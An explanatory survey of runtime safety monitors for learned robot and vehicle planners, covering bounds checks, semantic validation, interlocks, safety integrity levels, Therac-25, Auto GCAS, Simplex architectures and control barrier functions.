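# Runtime safety monitors for learned planners: checking physical limits and checking what a plan means

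## Learned planners and the monitors placed around them

A learned planner is a trained model that chooses what a machine does next. Driverless cars, household and factory robots and some drones use one. Its output may be a path to follow, a list of steps or motor commands. A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks the planner's choices while the machine is working and can block, change or replace them.

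The practice of putting a monitor around a complex system is older than machine learning. Nuclear power plants have protection systems, and trading venues have processes meant to prevent extreme price movements. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains that engineers want to limit how much of a complex system they have to trust, so they put the protection in a simpler part that detects approaching danger and acts on it.

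### From sensor to motor

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robotics, describes a robot's operation as a loop. Sensors measure the robot's body and its surroundings. Perception software turns the measurements into a description of the scene, such as where the mug is and which way a person is walking. The planner uses that description and the task to pick an action. A low-level controller converts the action into commands for individual joints or wheels, and the motors carry them out. The sensors then measure the result, and the loop repeats.

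The stages run at different speeds. In one robot hand from the survey, the planner sets a new target ten times a second, while the controller beneath it corrects the joints a thousand times a second. Observations are also already old when the robot acts on them. Gao and colleagues define an observation's age as the time between the measurement and the start of the action based on it. If a robot rolling at half a metre per second acts on an observation 200 milliseconds old, it has moved ten centimetres since its camera took the picture.

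Errors pass down the same chain. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point out that each boundary between stages can lose or alter information. Perception software may give a shape only a 60% probability of being a pedestrian. If it passes on only the label "pedestrian", or no label at all, the planner cannot recover that probability.

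### The planners in use

Driving software used to consist of separately engineered modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the move to "end-to-end" systems, in which developers train the parts together for the final driving behaviour. Some of these models output steering and throttle directly. Many output a trajectory, the positions the car should pass through next, and a controller steers the car along it.

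Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, uses a trajectory model at scale. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, based on state regulator data. By then the service covered 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design with three networks. One fuses camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data for fast reactions. The second, a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, interprets rare scenes. The third, the decoder, uses the outputs of both to generate the trajectory.

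Other planners produce a list of steps or a short program. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) names two early examples. SayCan used a language model as a robot's high-level planner, and Code as Policies used one to write the robot's program. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2 is a current example. It plans tasks that last several minutes and calls other models or navigation interfaces as tools to carry out each step (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*).

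One kind of model it can call is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Li and colleagues break a VLA into an encoder for the camera images, a language model that combines them with the instruction, and a decoder that produces the action. Mathematically the whole thing is a probability distribution,

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l),$$

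where $a_t$ is the action at time $t$, $o_{\le t}$ is everything the robot has observed so far, $l$ is the instruction and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The action may be a joint torque or a gripper velocity. Many VLAs output a "chunk", a short run of future movements, from a single observation.

A robot can use both kinds of planner. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes ER 2 choosing the steps while a VLA controls a full humanoid "from feet to fingertips".

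### Why nobody can review them line by line

In conventional control software, an engineer writes a rule such as "if the obstacle is closer than two metres, brake". A reviewer can find that line, trace it back to a requirement and test what happens on either side of two metres. A VLA has no such line. In OpenVLA, an openly released model with seven billion parameters, no identifiable group of parameters is the rule about hot drinks and toddlers. Zheng and colleagues write that engineers lose explicit specifications, predictable interfaces, traceable execution and independently checkable correctness.

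Training does not supply the missing rule. Li and colleagues explain that most VLAs learn by imitation, which means adjusting $\theta$ to maximize the probability of the actions recorded from human demonstrators. That objective contains no term for harm, so any caution in the model has to come from the demonstrations or from its earlier training on web data. Guan and colleagues describe a known weakness of imitation, in which a model that drifts away from what the expert did enters situations that are rare in its training data, where further errors compound the first.

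Testing is a limited way to show that a robot rarely fails, because it takes so many trials. Gao and colleagues calculate that if a robot completes $n$ independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$. Fifty clean trials are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 5.8%. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean trials, all under conditions that match the robot's real work.

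Mathematical proof is the other traditional tool, and it works on some neural networks. Zheng and colleagues cite verified controllers for an emergency braking system. Large general-purpose models are too big for these methods at present. Somebody also has to write down the property to prove, and a planner may work on embeddings, long lists of numbers that summarise an image, instead of on named objects with positions and velocities. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) calls writing formal specifications over such representations an open challenge.

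Zheng and colleagues conclude that capability should be separated from authority. The learned planner proposes an action, and another mechanism decides whether it reaches the motors. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued more bluntly for using more than a single model, saying that even the best models still hallucinate and that a car on the road has no refresh button. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument because it competes with companies that rely on a single end-to-end model, but the statistics of testing also support it.

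### Three places for a monitor

An input monitor sits between the sensors and the planner. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes simple versions, which check that readings stay in their normal range and arrive at their normal rate, and statistical versions, which measure how far current data have moved from the training data. Other monitors check the network's internal activity and raise an alarm at patterns that never occurred in training. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) classifies these separately, but they serve much the same purpose as input monitors, since they indicate that the model is in an unfamiliar situation.

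A plan monitor receives the proposed plan before the machine acts on it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate AI-based layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws. A plan written as a list of steps is well suited to this kind of monitoring because each step names an action and usually an object or a room.

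The last place to put a monitor is on the final command, just before it reaches the motors. A monitor here checks speeds, torques and positions, and usually runs faster than the planner. It may adjust an unsafe command or hand control to a simpler controller.

A monitor's position in the system limits what it can check. A plan may involve a child or a cup, but the torque command sent to the robot's elbow refers to neither. VLAs make it harder to check what a plan means because they output a short sequence of movements with no written steps, so the monitor has to infer the meaning of those movements from the instruction and the camera images.

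A runtime monitor has to be a component separate from the planner. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. This behaviour is useful, but it is part of the planner, so it does not count as a monitor.

### A hot drink for a child

Suppose a parent tells a home robot to take a mug of hot tea to the child on the sofa. The planner proposes to lift the mug, carry it upright across the room, stop at the sofa and hold it out.

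A **bounds check** tests whether a plan keeps measurable quantities, such as speed, force or distance, within fixed limits. For example, a plan passes if the arm moves at 0.3 metres per second against a limit of 0.5, the grip is firm but not strong enough to crack the mug, and the path clears the coffee table by 20 centimetres.

**Semantic validation** tests whether a plan is acceptable given what the objects, people, instructions and rules in the scene mean. A robot's plan to hand a child a hot liquid is fine if the child is fifteen but may scald a two-year-old, even with the same speed, grip and clearance. To catch this, the monitor needs information that the liquid is hot and the recipient is a toddler, plus a rule or model that connects the two. Waymo describes a similar problem in driving, where a vehicle ahead is on fire and the car may do better to turn around even though the lanes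 beside the fire are physically clear.

**Input validation** checks whether the sensor data or messages behind a plan can be trusted. Suppose the camera image is two seconds old and the toddler has since crawled off the sofa into the robot's path. The 20 centimetres of clearance no longer exist, and the conclusion about who is on the sofa is out of date. If the image is current but the perception software labels the toddler as an adult, semantic validation applies a sensible rule to the wrong person. Gao and colleagues point out that a program can verify a rule in formal logic exactly and still be wrong, because the terms in the rule do not match what is in the room.

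A timestamp would show that the image is old. The mislabelled toddler is harder to detect because every sensor is working properly. A plan can also be wrong when its inputs are healthy. Gao and colleagues note that a robot grasping the wrong cup may set off no system-health alarm.

### Errors, fallbacks and shared faults

A monitor can make two kinds of error. A **missed hazard** is an unsafe plan that it allows, such as bringing the tea to the toddler. A **false alarm** is a safe plan that it blocks, such as bringing the toddler a cup of cold milk. Many monitors compute a risk score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more hazards but also blocks more safe plans.

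Because hazards are rare, even an accurate monitor can block far more safe plans than unsafe ones. If one in 10,000 of a robot's plans is unsafe, a monitor that catches 99% of unsafe plans and wrongly blocks 1% of safe ones will block about 100 safe plans for every unsafe plan it stops. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies monitors to vision-based aircraft landing, concludes that individual monitors still leave the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use. False alarms are also hard to count. If the robot stops and no accident follows, the alarm may have prevented one, so Gao and colleagues want independent evidence before anyone calls the alarm false.

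Some monitors can give a third answer. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) mentions one that reports "unknown" when evidence is missing. That answer doesn't determine what the machine should do next.

A machine's **fallback** is what it does instead of a rejected plan. Zheng and colleagues give emergency braking and a safe hover as examples. Stopping is sometimes a bad choice, even though it is the obvious one. Gao and colleagues point out that a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over. A tea-carrying robot that halts at the sofa is still holding a hot mug within a toddler's reach.

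A **common-cause failure** is one fault that disables both the planner and the monitor meant to catch its errors. The robot's single camera could be a source of such a fault, and Gao and colleagues add shared power, memory, scheduling and position estimates. A monitor can also be only partly separate from the planner. In Waymo's 2025 description, the same decoder generates the trajectories and signals for validating them, so an error there could in principle affect both, although Waymo calls its validation layer independent.

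### Four views of what to check

Advocates of hard limits want the monitor to enforce bounds on quantities such as speed, force and distance, because a small, well-understood program can check them. Advocates of semantic validation want it to judge what the plan means, arguing that a plan can respect every physical limit and still injure someone. Others would check the inputs and evidence first, since a check on a plan is only as good as the information it uses. Still others would combine the checks, expecting each to catch failures the others miss.

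## The case for hard limits: interlocks, watchdogs and flight envelopes

The long-established monitors in chemical plants, lifts and aircraft are mostly bounds checks. Their designers want a safety function to be simple, separate from the equipment it guards, and provable. A device that compares one pressure with one number can fail in only a few ways, and an engineer can list them. If the device has its own sensor and power supply, it keeps working when the main computer crashes. A numerical limit also gives the engineer something definite to test or prove.

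Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, add that the proof does not get harder as the main controller gets more complicated. The monitor takes the machine's state and the proposed command and outputs a safe command, whatever produced the proposal. Its designers don't have to analyse how well the controller flies or drives, or repeat the verification when the controller changes. This suits learned planners, which developers retrain often.

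### Interlocks and watchdogs

An **interlock** makes an action impossible until a stated condition holds. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a lift, which cannot move while its doors are open and cannot open its doors while it is moving. In a typical lift, each door has a switch that closes only when the door is shut and locked. The switches are wired in series, so one open door breaks the circuit and cuts power to the motor and to the electromagnet that holds the brake off. A spring then clamps the brake. The lift stops without any decision by software, and a power cut stops it in the same way.

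A **watchdog** is a timer that triggers a reset or safe state unless a program restarts it in time. Suppose a motor controller repeats its calculations every 10 milliseconds and, at the end of each cycle, restarts a separate hardware timer set to 50 milliseconds. If the program hangs, the timer runs out and resets the processor or cuts power to the motor. Some watchdogs also treat a restart that comes too early as a fault, because a program stuck in a short loop might otherwise keep restarting the timer.

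A watchdog can only detect that a program has stopped or is no longer restarting the timer on schedule. A program that restarts it on schedule will pass even if it is computing nonsense. Hobbs and colleagues therefore list these "heartbeat" signals alongside range checks on the incoming data.

### A pressure trip, step by step

Process plants use safety instrumented systems. Each has a sensor, a logic solver that determines whether action is needed, and a final element, such as a valve, that acts on the process.

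Take a chemical reactor that normally runs at 10 bar, in a vessel built for 16. An ordinary control computer adjusts a feed valve to hold the pressure steady. If that valve sticks open, the pressure climbs and the safety instrumented system takes over:

1. A pressure transmitter, separate from the one the control computer uses, sends its reading to the logic solver.
2. The logic solver compares the reading with a trip point of 13 bar.
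3. Above 13 bar, it cuts the current to a small solenoid valve.
4. The solenoid valve releases the compressed air that holds a second, separate feed valve open.
5. A spring closes that valve, and it stays closed until an operator finds the cause and resets the system.

The trip point is below 16 bar because the chain takes time to act. If the pressure rises by 0.2 bar a second and the valve needs five seconds to close, the vessel reaches 14 bar before the flow stops. The valve is also designed to close on common faults such as a broken wire, a power cut or a loss of compressed air, which interrupts production but protects the vessel.

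Faults in the transmitter are harder to deal with, because a transmitter stuck at 10 bar appears to be working normally. Many plants install three transmitters and trip when any two read high, so one bad transmitter cannot cause a false alarm or block a real trip. Three identical transmitters can still suffer a common-cause failure, for instance if the pipes leading to all of them freeze on the same night. Separation has to cover the data network too, because attackers have planted malware in a plant's safety controllers.

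### Safety integrity levels

Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, distinguishes what a safety function must do from how likely it must be to do it. For the reactor, the first requirement might be "close the feed valve within five seconds when the pressure passes 13 bar". The second would be a limit on how often the trip may fail when it is needed.

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts the second kind of requirement into four safety integrity levels. For a function that acts only occasionally, known as a demand-mode function, the measure is the average probability of failure on demand. This is the usual kind in process plants, according to the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024). For a function that works continuously or very often, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead.

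| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Reduction in risk | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | 0.000001 to 0.00001 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 0.000000001 to 0.00000001 |

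If the reactor's pressure would pass 13 bar once every five years and the trip fails on one demand in 200, an unprotected overpressure should happen about once in a thousand years. A trip with that failure rate on demand falls in level 2.

Engineers estimate the probability from failure rates and test intervals. Suppose a part develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate $\lambda$ per hour, and technicians test it every $\tau$ hours. A fault can appear at any point between tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The probability that the part is broken when the plant needs it is therefore approximately

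$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{\lambda \tau}{2}.$$

Say the reactor's shut-off valve develops two hidden faults per million hours and is tested once a year (every 8,760 hours). Its probability of failure is about 0.0088. Adding 0.0022 for the transmitter and 0.0001 for the logic solver brings the total to 0.011, which only reaches level 1. Testing the valve every six months halves its probability of failure and lowers the total to 0.0067, which is within level 2. Most of the total comes from the valve, so a better logic solver would hardly reduce it.

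ABB's *SIL Methodology*, a brochure from a maker of industrial control equipment, lists two conditions for reaching a safety integrity level (SIL) in addition to a low enough probability of failure, which are architectural constraints and systematic capability.

Architectural constraints set how much redundancy the hardware needs. They depend partly on the safe failure fraction, the share of a device's failures that are either harmless or caught by its own diagnostics. A reference chart from the instrument maker PR electronics shows that the standard is stricter for complex devices. Under one of the standard's two routes, a simple device with well-understood failures and no backup can reach level 2 with a safe failure fraction of 60%, while a microprocessor-based device needs 90%. Under the other route, a level 3 function must keep working after one hardware fault and a level 4 function after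 two.

Systematic capability covers mistakes in the specification, design and software. Valves wear out at random, but a software bug causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise, and every copy of the program contains the same bug. The standard therefore requires evidence of how the work was done, including how it was reviewed and tested and how independent the assessors were. The current edition dates from 2010, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the next edition.

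### The Therac-25 accidents

The best-known argument for keeping interlocks in hardware comes from accidents with the Therac-25, a cancer treatment machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold in the 1980s. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The machine could treat a patient with electrons or X-rays. For electron treatment, it used a weak beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For X-rays, it fired a beam with roughly a hundred times the current at a metal target, which turned the electrons into X-rays. A turntable moved the correct equipment into the beam's path. The main danger was firing the strong beam with the turntable in the electron position, because the full current would then reach the patient.

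An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent protective circuits to prevent radiation overdoses. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and three died as a result.

At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. Part of the software missed the correction while the machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets. The turntable went to the electron position, but the beam stayed at X-ray strength. The screen showed only "Malfunction 54". The operator was used to frequent harmless stops and pressed the key to proceed, which fired the beam again. The doctor had prescribed 180 rads, and later estimates of the dose ranged from 16,500 to 25,000.

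A different bug caused the overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program added one to a counter on each pass through its set-up routine and skipped the turntable check whenever the counter read zero. The counter could only hold values up to 255, so it rolled over to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the program did not check the turntable.

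The Therac-20 is close to a controlled comparison, because its software also contained the Tyler bug. At the University of Chicago, students learning to use one entered unusual sequences that blew fuses and tripped breakers. The hardware stopped the beam, and nobody received an overdose.

Leveson and Turner warn against blaming a single cause. They also criticise AECL's testing, its handling of accident reports and its confidence in its own numbers. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors, yet it put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion. After the accidents, the company added independent hardware that could shut off the beam.

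### Flight envelope protection

Aircraft designers apply hard limits to a machine that a person is steering. In a fly-by-wire airliner, the pilot's stick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, uses these computers to keep the aircraft inside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads that it can safely fly. The flight envelope is one example of a **safe envelope**, the set of states a machine is allowed to be in.

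When the A320's flaps are retracted, its normal control mode keeps the load between −1g and 2.5g, where 1g is ordinary weight. It also limits pitch to 30 degrees nose up and 15 degrees nose down, and bank to 67 degrees. The bank limit matches the upper load limit, because a level turn at bank angle $\phi$ loads the wings with $1/\cos\phi$ times the aircraft's weight, which is about 2.5 times at 67 degrees.

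The computers also limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, because a wing that goes past its maximum angle stalls and loses lift. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back, and the computers will make the aircraft climb as steeply as it can without stalling. In an aircraft without this protection, the pilot would have to judge by feel how far to pull back.

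Designers disagree about how absolute such limits should be. Boeing's 777 resists a pilot who approaches a limit but lets the pilot exceed it by applying enough force, on the view that an emergency may justify overstressing the aircraft. On an Airbus, the hard limits apply only while the computers have reliable sensor data. When the data conflict, the aircraft switches to a control mode with fewer protections. False sensor data have contributed to several crashes.

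### The F-16's ground collision avoidance

An aircraft can fly into a hillside with wings level, at normal speed and 1g, without leaving its flight envelope. In *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, Weber (2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes of this type. Cockpit warnings did not reduce these crashes enough, so the US Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control of the aircraft.

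In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly 9g. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. Hobbs and colleagues recount how Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The system has to act while a recovery is still possible, which is earlier than the moment when the aircraft breaks a limit. Hobbs and colleagues explain this with a car driving at a wall. A car two feet away at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything, but it has already left the safe envelope because no amount of braking will save it. If the car can brake at a rate $a$ and the wall is a distance $d$ away, its speed $v$ is safe only while

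$$v^2 \le 2ad.$$

At 20 metres, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, the limit is about 64 kilometres per hour.

No such simple formula exists for a jet over mountains, so Auto GCAS simulates the escape. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares that path with a terrain profile built from elevation data stored on board. When the predicted path touches the terrain profile, according to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls about 5g until it is clear of the terrain, then returns control to the pilot.

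The F-16 has only this one manoeuvre. A computer could calculate a better escape for each situation, but a preset manoeuvre can be verified in advance, needs little computing power, and is familiar to pilots from their training.

The strength of the pull determines how late the system can wait. For an aircraft diving at an angle $\gamma$ and pulling $n$ times its weight at constant speed $v$, the height lost in the pull-up is

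$$\Delta h = \frac{v^2}{g}\ln\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1}.$$

An aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 200 metres per second loses about 290 metres of altitude in a 5g pull-up and about 1,050 in a 2g one. The gentler manoeuvre has to start much higher, where the pilot may still be diving on purpose, so the alarm would be false. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) also links hard pulls to low false-alarm rates.

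### Designing out false alarms

Pilots call an unneeded activation a nuisance, and the developers treated nuisances as a threat to the whole project. In a psychological study that Hobbs and colleagues cite, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The developers therefore ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions", the system's purpose, third.

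In a 1995 flight study of what counts as interference, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and dive angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited before a recovery would have just scraped the terrain. From the results they chose a threshold of 1.5 seconds. If the automatic recovery starts with less than 1.5 seconds remaining, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the system does not interrupt anything the pilot meant to do.

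Other rules cover situations in which the measurements would be misleading. Auto GCAS does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow to complete the manoeuvre. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, switch the system off, or choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying. According to Air Combat Command, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure over 103 flights in tests that ended in 2010.

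In the latest count, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business said on 2 December 2026 that the company's Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the same figures. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, possibly because it is older.

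Deciding what counts as a rescue takes judgement, because nobody can rerun the flight without the system. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reported that the Air Force Safety Center credited the system with three F-22 rescues, while Lockheed Martin accepted only one. In one disputed case, the system sounded a warning and the pilot recovered without further help. The evidence is much stronger for the unconscious student over Arizona.

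The F-16's low false-alarm rate has been hard to reproduce in small civilian aircraft. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested a NASA version tuned for light aircraft. In more than 60,000 simulated situations, its protection rate was 98.5%. But when they replayed more than 8,000 recorded flights, the system would have intervened unnecessarily on more than 30% of them, mostly near airports. Some of those pilots were practising landings, and an aircraft descending towards a runway looks much like one about to crash. Errors in the recorded altitudes caused some of the false alarms, so the true rate may be lower. LeClair and colleagues saw few false alarms in test flights of NASA software, but those flights totalled only 61 hours.

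### What the engineers concede

A bounds check works only if somebody has already identified the hazard and found a way to measure it. The reactor's pressure trip does nothing about a toxic leak at 10 bar. Auto GCAS can only avoid terrain in its database, and LeClair and colleagues list a badly managed database among the things that could undermine the system. Even accurate measurements of height, speed and descent rate do not show whether the pilot intends to land, so the developers had to specify separately when the system should not intervene.

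The proofs also depend on a mathematical model of the machine. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system differs significantly from it. A heavier load or worn brakes would shrink the car's safe envelope, but the monitor would keep using the old one. Designers can allow for a range of possible behaviour, but the wider the range, the earlier the monitor has to intervene.

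A monitor with the power to act can also cause an accident. If the F-16's navigation unit failed, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. So the system disables itself when it detects a fault in equipment it depends on, which leaves the pilot without its protection. The developers accepted that because they ranked "do no harm" above "prevent collisions".

Finally, the system needs a safe state to go to. On the Therac-25, switching off the beam ends the danger at once. Closing a reactor's feed valve may not be enough, because some reactions keep producing heat and also need emergency cooling or venting. Hobbs and colleagues note that cars can stop somewhere safe, while a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying and may need to circle where it won't hit anything. It can do that only until it runs out of fuel.

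## Hard limits applied to learned planners

A monitor like Auto GCAS works the same way whatever produces the commands, so engineers can also use one with a neural network. The monitor needs the machine's state, the proposed command, and a dynamics model (equations that predict how the machine will move).

The main methods test where a command leads, because checking only the current state would reveal the danger too late, as with a car speeding toward a wall. They differ in how far ahead they check and in what they send to the motors when a command fails the test.

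### Simplex: a switch and a trusted backup

The Simplex architecture has an untrusted controller (here the learned planner), a simple backup controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that switches between the two. Its inventors wanted a safe way to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025). Zheng and colleagues now propose Simplex as the runtime layer for machines that use large pretrained models.

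The switch depends on the backup's recovery region. This is the set of states from which the backup can bring the machine to safety without breaking a limit on the way. In every control cycle, the decision module predicts where the planner's command would take the machine by the next cycle. Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022), in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, write the rule as

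$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if } \phi_1^{u_{\text{des}}}(x) \in \mathcal{C}_S \\ u_{\text{b}} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $x$ is the current state, $u_{\text{des}}$ is the planner's command, $u_{\text{b}}$ is the backup's command and $\phi_1^{u_{\text{des}}}(x)$ is the predicted next state. $\mathcal{C}_S$ is the safe set, which here is the recovery region.

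For example, a robot moving at its top speed of 1.5 metres per second must stay at least 0.5 metres from a wall. Its control cycle lasts 0.1 seconds, and its backup brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 1.125 metres to stop. At 1.8 metres from the wall, the planner commands full speed. This would bring the robot to 1.65 metres and leave 1.15 metres for braking, so the monitor allows the command. One cycle later, the planner commands full speed again, which would bring the robot to 1.5 metres and leave only 1 metre for braking. The backup therefore takes over and stops the robot 0.525 metres from the wall.

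The machine is provably safe whatever the planner proposes, because it starts inside the recovery region, each command that passes the check keeps it there, and the backup can handle any state in the region. For a robot and a wall, an engineer can calculate the recovery region in advance. For more complicated machines, the monitor may have to simulate the backup in every cycle, as Auto GCAS does.

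Real monitors sample the machine's state at intervals, and the machine moves between samples. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues used a theorem prover at NASA to check the Simplex argument without defining the untrusted controller. To apply their result, an engineer must show that the system starts safe, that between two samples the untrusted controller cannot break the limit or put the machine in a state from which the backup cannot recover, and that the backup keeps the machine safe once it takes over.

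One of their examples has two drones flying towards each other, each at up to $V$ metres per second. They must stay a distance $D$ apart, either lengthwise or sideways. The backup moves one drone aside with acceleration $A$, and the monitor samples every $\tau$ seconds. The planner may keep control only while the gap is larger than

$$D + 2V\left(\tau + \sqrt{\frac{2D}{A}}\right).$$

With $D$ at 10 metres, $V$ at 10 metres per second and $A$ at 5 metres per second squared, the sideways move takes two seconds. Sampling every 0.1 seconds requires a gap of 52 metres, and sampling once a second requires 70 metres. The proof needs a known top speed to bound what the planner can do between samples.

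### Simplex without a verified backup

A verified backup can be hard to build for a machine with complicated dynamics. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the need for one by checking each escape plan while the machine is running:

1. The learned planner proposes its next command.
2. A backup planner, which may be another neural network, builds an escape plan that begins with that command. For the robot, it might be "drive forward for 0.1 seconds, then brake to a stop".
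3. The decision module simulates the whole plan, including its last command repeated forever.
4. If the plan never breaks a limit, the module stores it and carries out its first command.
5. If the plan fails, or the simulation takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

The machine always stores a checked plan, so it stays safe even if both planners produce nonsense. The proof requires a safe plan at the start, a decision module that never accepts an unsafe plan, and an accurate dynamics model. It also requires the plan to end in a safe state, and stopping is sometimes unsafe.

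A module that rejected every new plan would satisfy the same theorem but be useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which gives three conditions under which the learned planner keeps control throughout. The learned planner's commands must always leave an escape, the backup planner must find an escape whenever one exists, and the module must accept every safe plan. In one of their simulations, neural networks steered a group of F-16s across a circle, and two collided. With the monitor added, 15 aircraft crossed while staying 1,500 feet apart.

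### Control barrier functions

Simplex discards an unsafe command, whereas a **safety filter** changes it as little as possible to make it safe. Many filters use a control barrier function $h(x)$, which is zero or more when the machine's state $x$ is safe. For the robot, $h = d - 0.5$, where $d$ is the distance to the wall in metres. Engineers usually write $h$ by hand, although some recent filters take their limits from a language model.

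Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem that Nagumo published in the 1940s. A machine stays in the safe set if $h$ is never falling at the boundary, where $h = 0$. On its own, that condition would let the robot drive at full speed until it reached the boundary. The modern version applies everywhere in the safe set:

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x).$$

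Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under command $u$, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. (The general theory allows any increasing function of $h$ that is zero at zero.) Far from the boundary $h$ may fall quickly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. Among the commands that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one nearest to the planner's:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x).$$

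If the robot's command is its speed $v$ towards the wall, then $\dot h = -v$, and the condition becomes $v \le \alpha(d - 0.5)$. With $\alpha$ at 1 per second, the robot may drive at up to 1.5 metres per second when it is 2 metres away and 0.5 when it is 1 metre away. At 1 metre, the filter leaves a command of 0.4 metres per second unchanged and reduces a command of 1.2 to 0.5. If the planner always commands full speed, a robot that starts 2 metres from the wall is 1.05 metres away after one second and 0.57 after three, and it never quite reaches the 0.5-metre margin.

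Ames and colleagues prove that a controller keeps the machine in the safe set if it satisfies the condition and its commands change smoothly enough with the state. The controller also brings the machine back if noise or a modelling error pushes it out. For example, at 0.4 metres from the wall, $h$ is $-0.1$, so the robot has to back away at 0.1 metres per second or more.

*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extended the theory to models whose equations are slightly wrong. A small error may reduce the margin only slightly. If the robot's wheels always roll 0.1 metres per second faster than commanded and the planner keeps pushing forward, the robot settles 0.4 metres from the wall instead of 0.5.

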